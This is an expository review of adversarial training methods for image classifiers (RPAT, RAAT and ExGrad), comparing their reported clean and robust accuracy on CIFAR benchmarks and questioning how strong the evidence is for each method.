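Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training makes networks too insensitive to perturbations. They compared a network's class scores before and after an attack. In an ordinary network, the scores changed more on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In a PGD-trained network, they changed less on images where the attack succeeded. Wang and Liu conclude that the PGD-trained network has already learned to give these images stable scores, and that the attacks succeed because the decision boundary is too close to the images.

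This evidence has a simpler explanation. If the correct class leads by only a small margin, a small change in scores is enough to change the prediction. The failures also include images that the network mislabels without any attack. With 83% clean accuracy and 51% accuracy under PGD, these images make up about a third of all failures.

Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, adds a penalty based on a point x̃ partway between the clean image x and the attacked image x′. With class scores z and x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), it penalises the squared difference between

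[z(x̃) − z(x)]/α and [z(x′) − z(x̃)]/(1 − α)

They use α = 0.5, so the scores should change equally over each half of the path from the clean image to the attacked one. A score that starts at 3 and ends at 1 should be 2 halfway. This is a local linearity penalty on the scores, related to CURE and LLR. The usual loss on attacked images, not this penalty, has to limit how steeply the scores change.

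Adding the RPAT penalty to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2%, PGD-20 accuracy from 50.6% to 51.3% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. The gain was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking. Wang and Liu tested 24 combinations of dataset, norm and existing training method, and RPAT raised both clean and AutoAttack accuracy in 20 of them. RPAT therefore seems to improve the trade-off, though usually by only a percentage point or two.

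RPAT helps less when added to a stronger baseline. Wang and Liu also added it to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the weights over training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.0%. In the same comparison, a 2026 paper by an overlapping team lists RPAT at 82.3% and 50.8%, almost no gain.

### Matching changes in the input and inside the network

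That later paper, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), attributes the conflict to a mismatch between images and the network's internal, or latent, representations of them. Ideally, as an image moves towards its attacked version, the representation in every layer would change in proportion. This applies the straight-line condition behind RPAT throughout the network.

The argument begins with an experiment on "boundary samples", which are correctly classified training images that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make the network misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on all the other images greatly weakened robustness. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in single-step training, where a smaller perturbation budget for the least confident images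 raised both clean and robust accuracy. But the boundary-sample experiment doesn't directly measure any mismatch between images and representations, so the explanation is more speculative than the finding.

The resulting method, RAAT, uses a small fixed perturbation for boundary samples and adds a consistency penalty. For the penalty, RAAT attacks two randomly altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and blends the attacked images. It trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to a mixture of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

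Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with PGD training on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 50.34% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 53.50% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 54.37% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 57.64% | 51.76% |

More than 60% of the gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. The rest is still an improvement, because clean accuracy rises slightly on the smaller network and stays the same on the larger one.

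However, plain PGD training is an easy baseline to beat. Consistency-AT, an earlier method that also uses two altered versions of each image, reached 83.4% clean accuracy and 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the ResNet-18. RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT is within the variation between runs.

### Subtracting the clean gradient

Conflict-aware training gives the clean gradient more weight when the two objectives disagree. ExGrad, the method of Ye and colleagues, usually subtracts some of the clean gradient instead. It combines only gradients with respect to the weights and uses input gradients only in the PGD attack that generates the training examples, so its results provide little evidence about local gradient alignment.

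ExGrad combines three gradients: one from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images after a small change to the weights that raises the loss, called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). For each batch, ExGrad takes a trial step along each gradient, measures how the correct class's lead changes on the attacked images, and undoes the step. It then combines the gradients using the coefficients it predicts will improve those leads most. The coefficients may be negative, but they must add up to 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares can't exceed a radius R.

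With R = 1, the average coefficients at the best checkpoints were −0.33 for the clean gradient, 0.60 for the adversarial gradient and 0.73 for the AWP gradient. An update with a negative clean coefficient can still lower the clean loss, because the other two gradients may point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient. For example, if the clean gradient were (1, 0) and the other two were both (0.8, 1), the combined update would be about (0.73, 1.33), which lowers the clean loss. Over the last 50 epochs, the update pointed against the clean gradient in no batches at R = 0.8, in 0.9% of batches at R = 1.0 and in 22% at R = 1.2.

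The natural baseline is training with the AWP gradient alone. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a 28-layer network, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

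At the two larger radii, PGD-20 accuracy rises by about 2.5 points, but clean and AutoAttack accuracy fall. This is probably because ExGrad sets its coefficients using PGD examples, so it improves resistance to PGD more than to other attacks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the attack.

This also weakens their main evidence for subtraction. In runs with a fixed clean coefficient, lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 reduced clean accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2% and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 55.5% to 57.4%. They don't report AutoAttack accuracy for these runs, and the improvement might not hold under that attack.

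The smallest radius does better, raising clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a point and leaving AutoAttack accuracy within the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, it clearly improves both, from 54.0% to 57.8% on clean images and from 25.8% to 27.5% under AutoAttack. The pattern doesn't hold for a larger network on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy falls by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.5. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ExGrad beats AWP on both measures, but plain PGD training is 2.3 points more accurate on clean images and only 0.6 points less robust. ExGrad also takes 45% longer per epoch than AWP, so a fair comparison would give the baselines the same extra computation.
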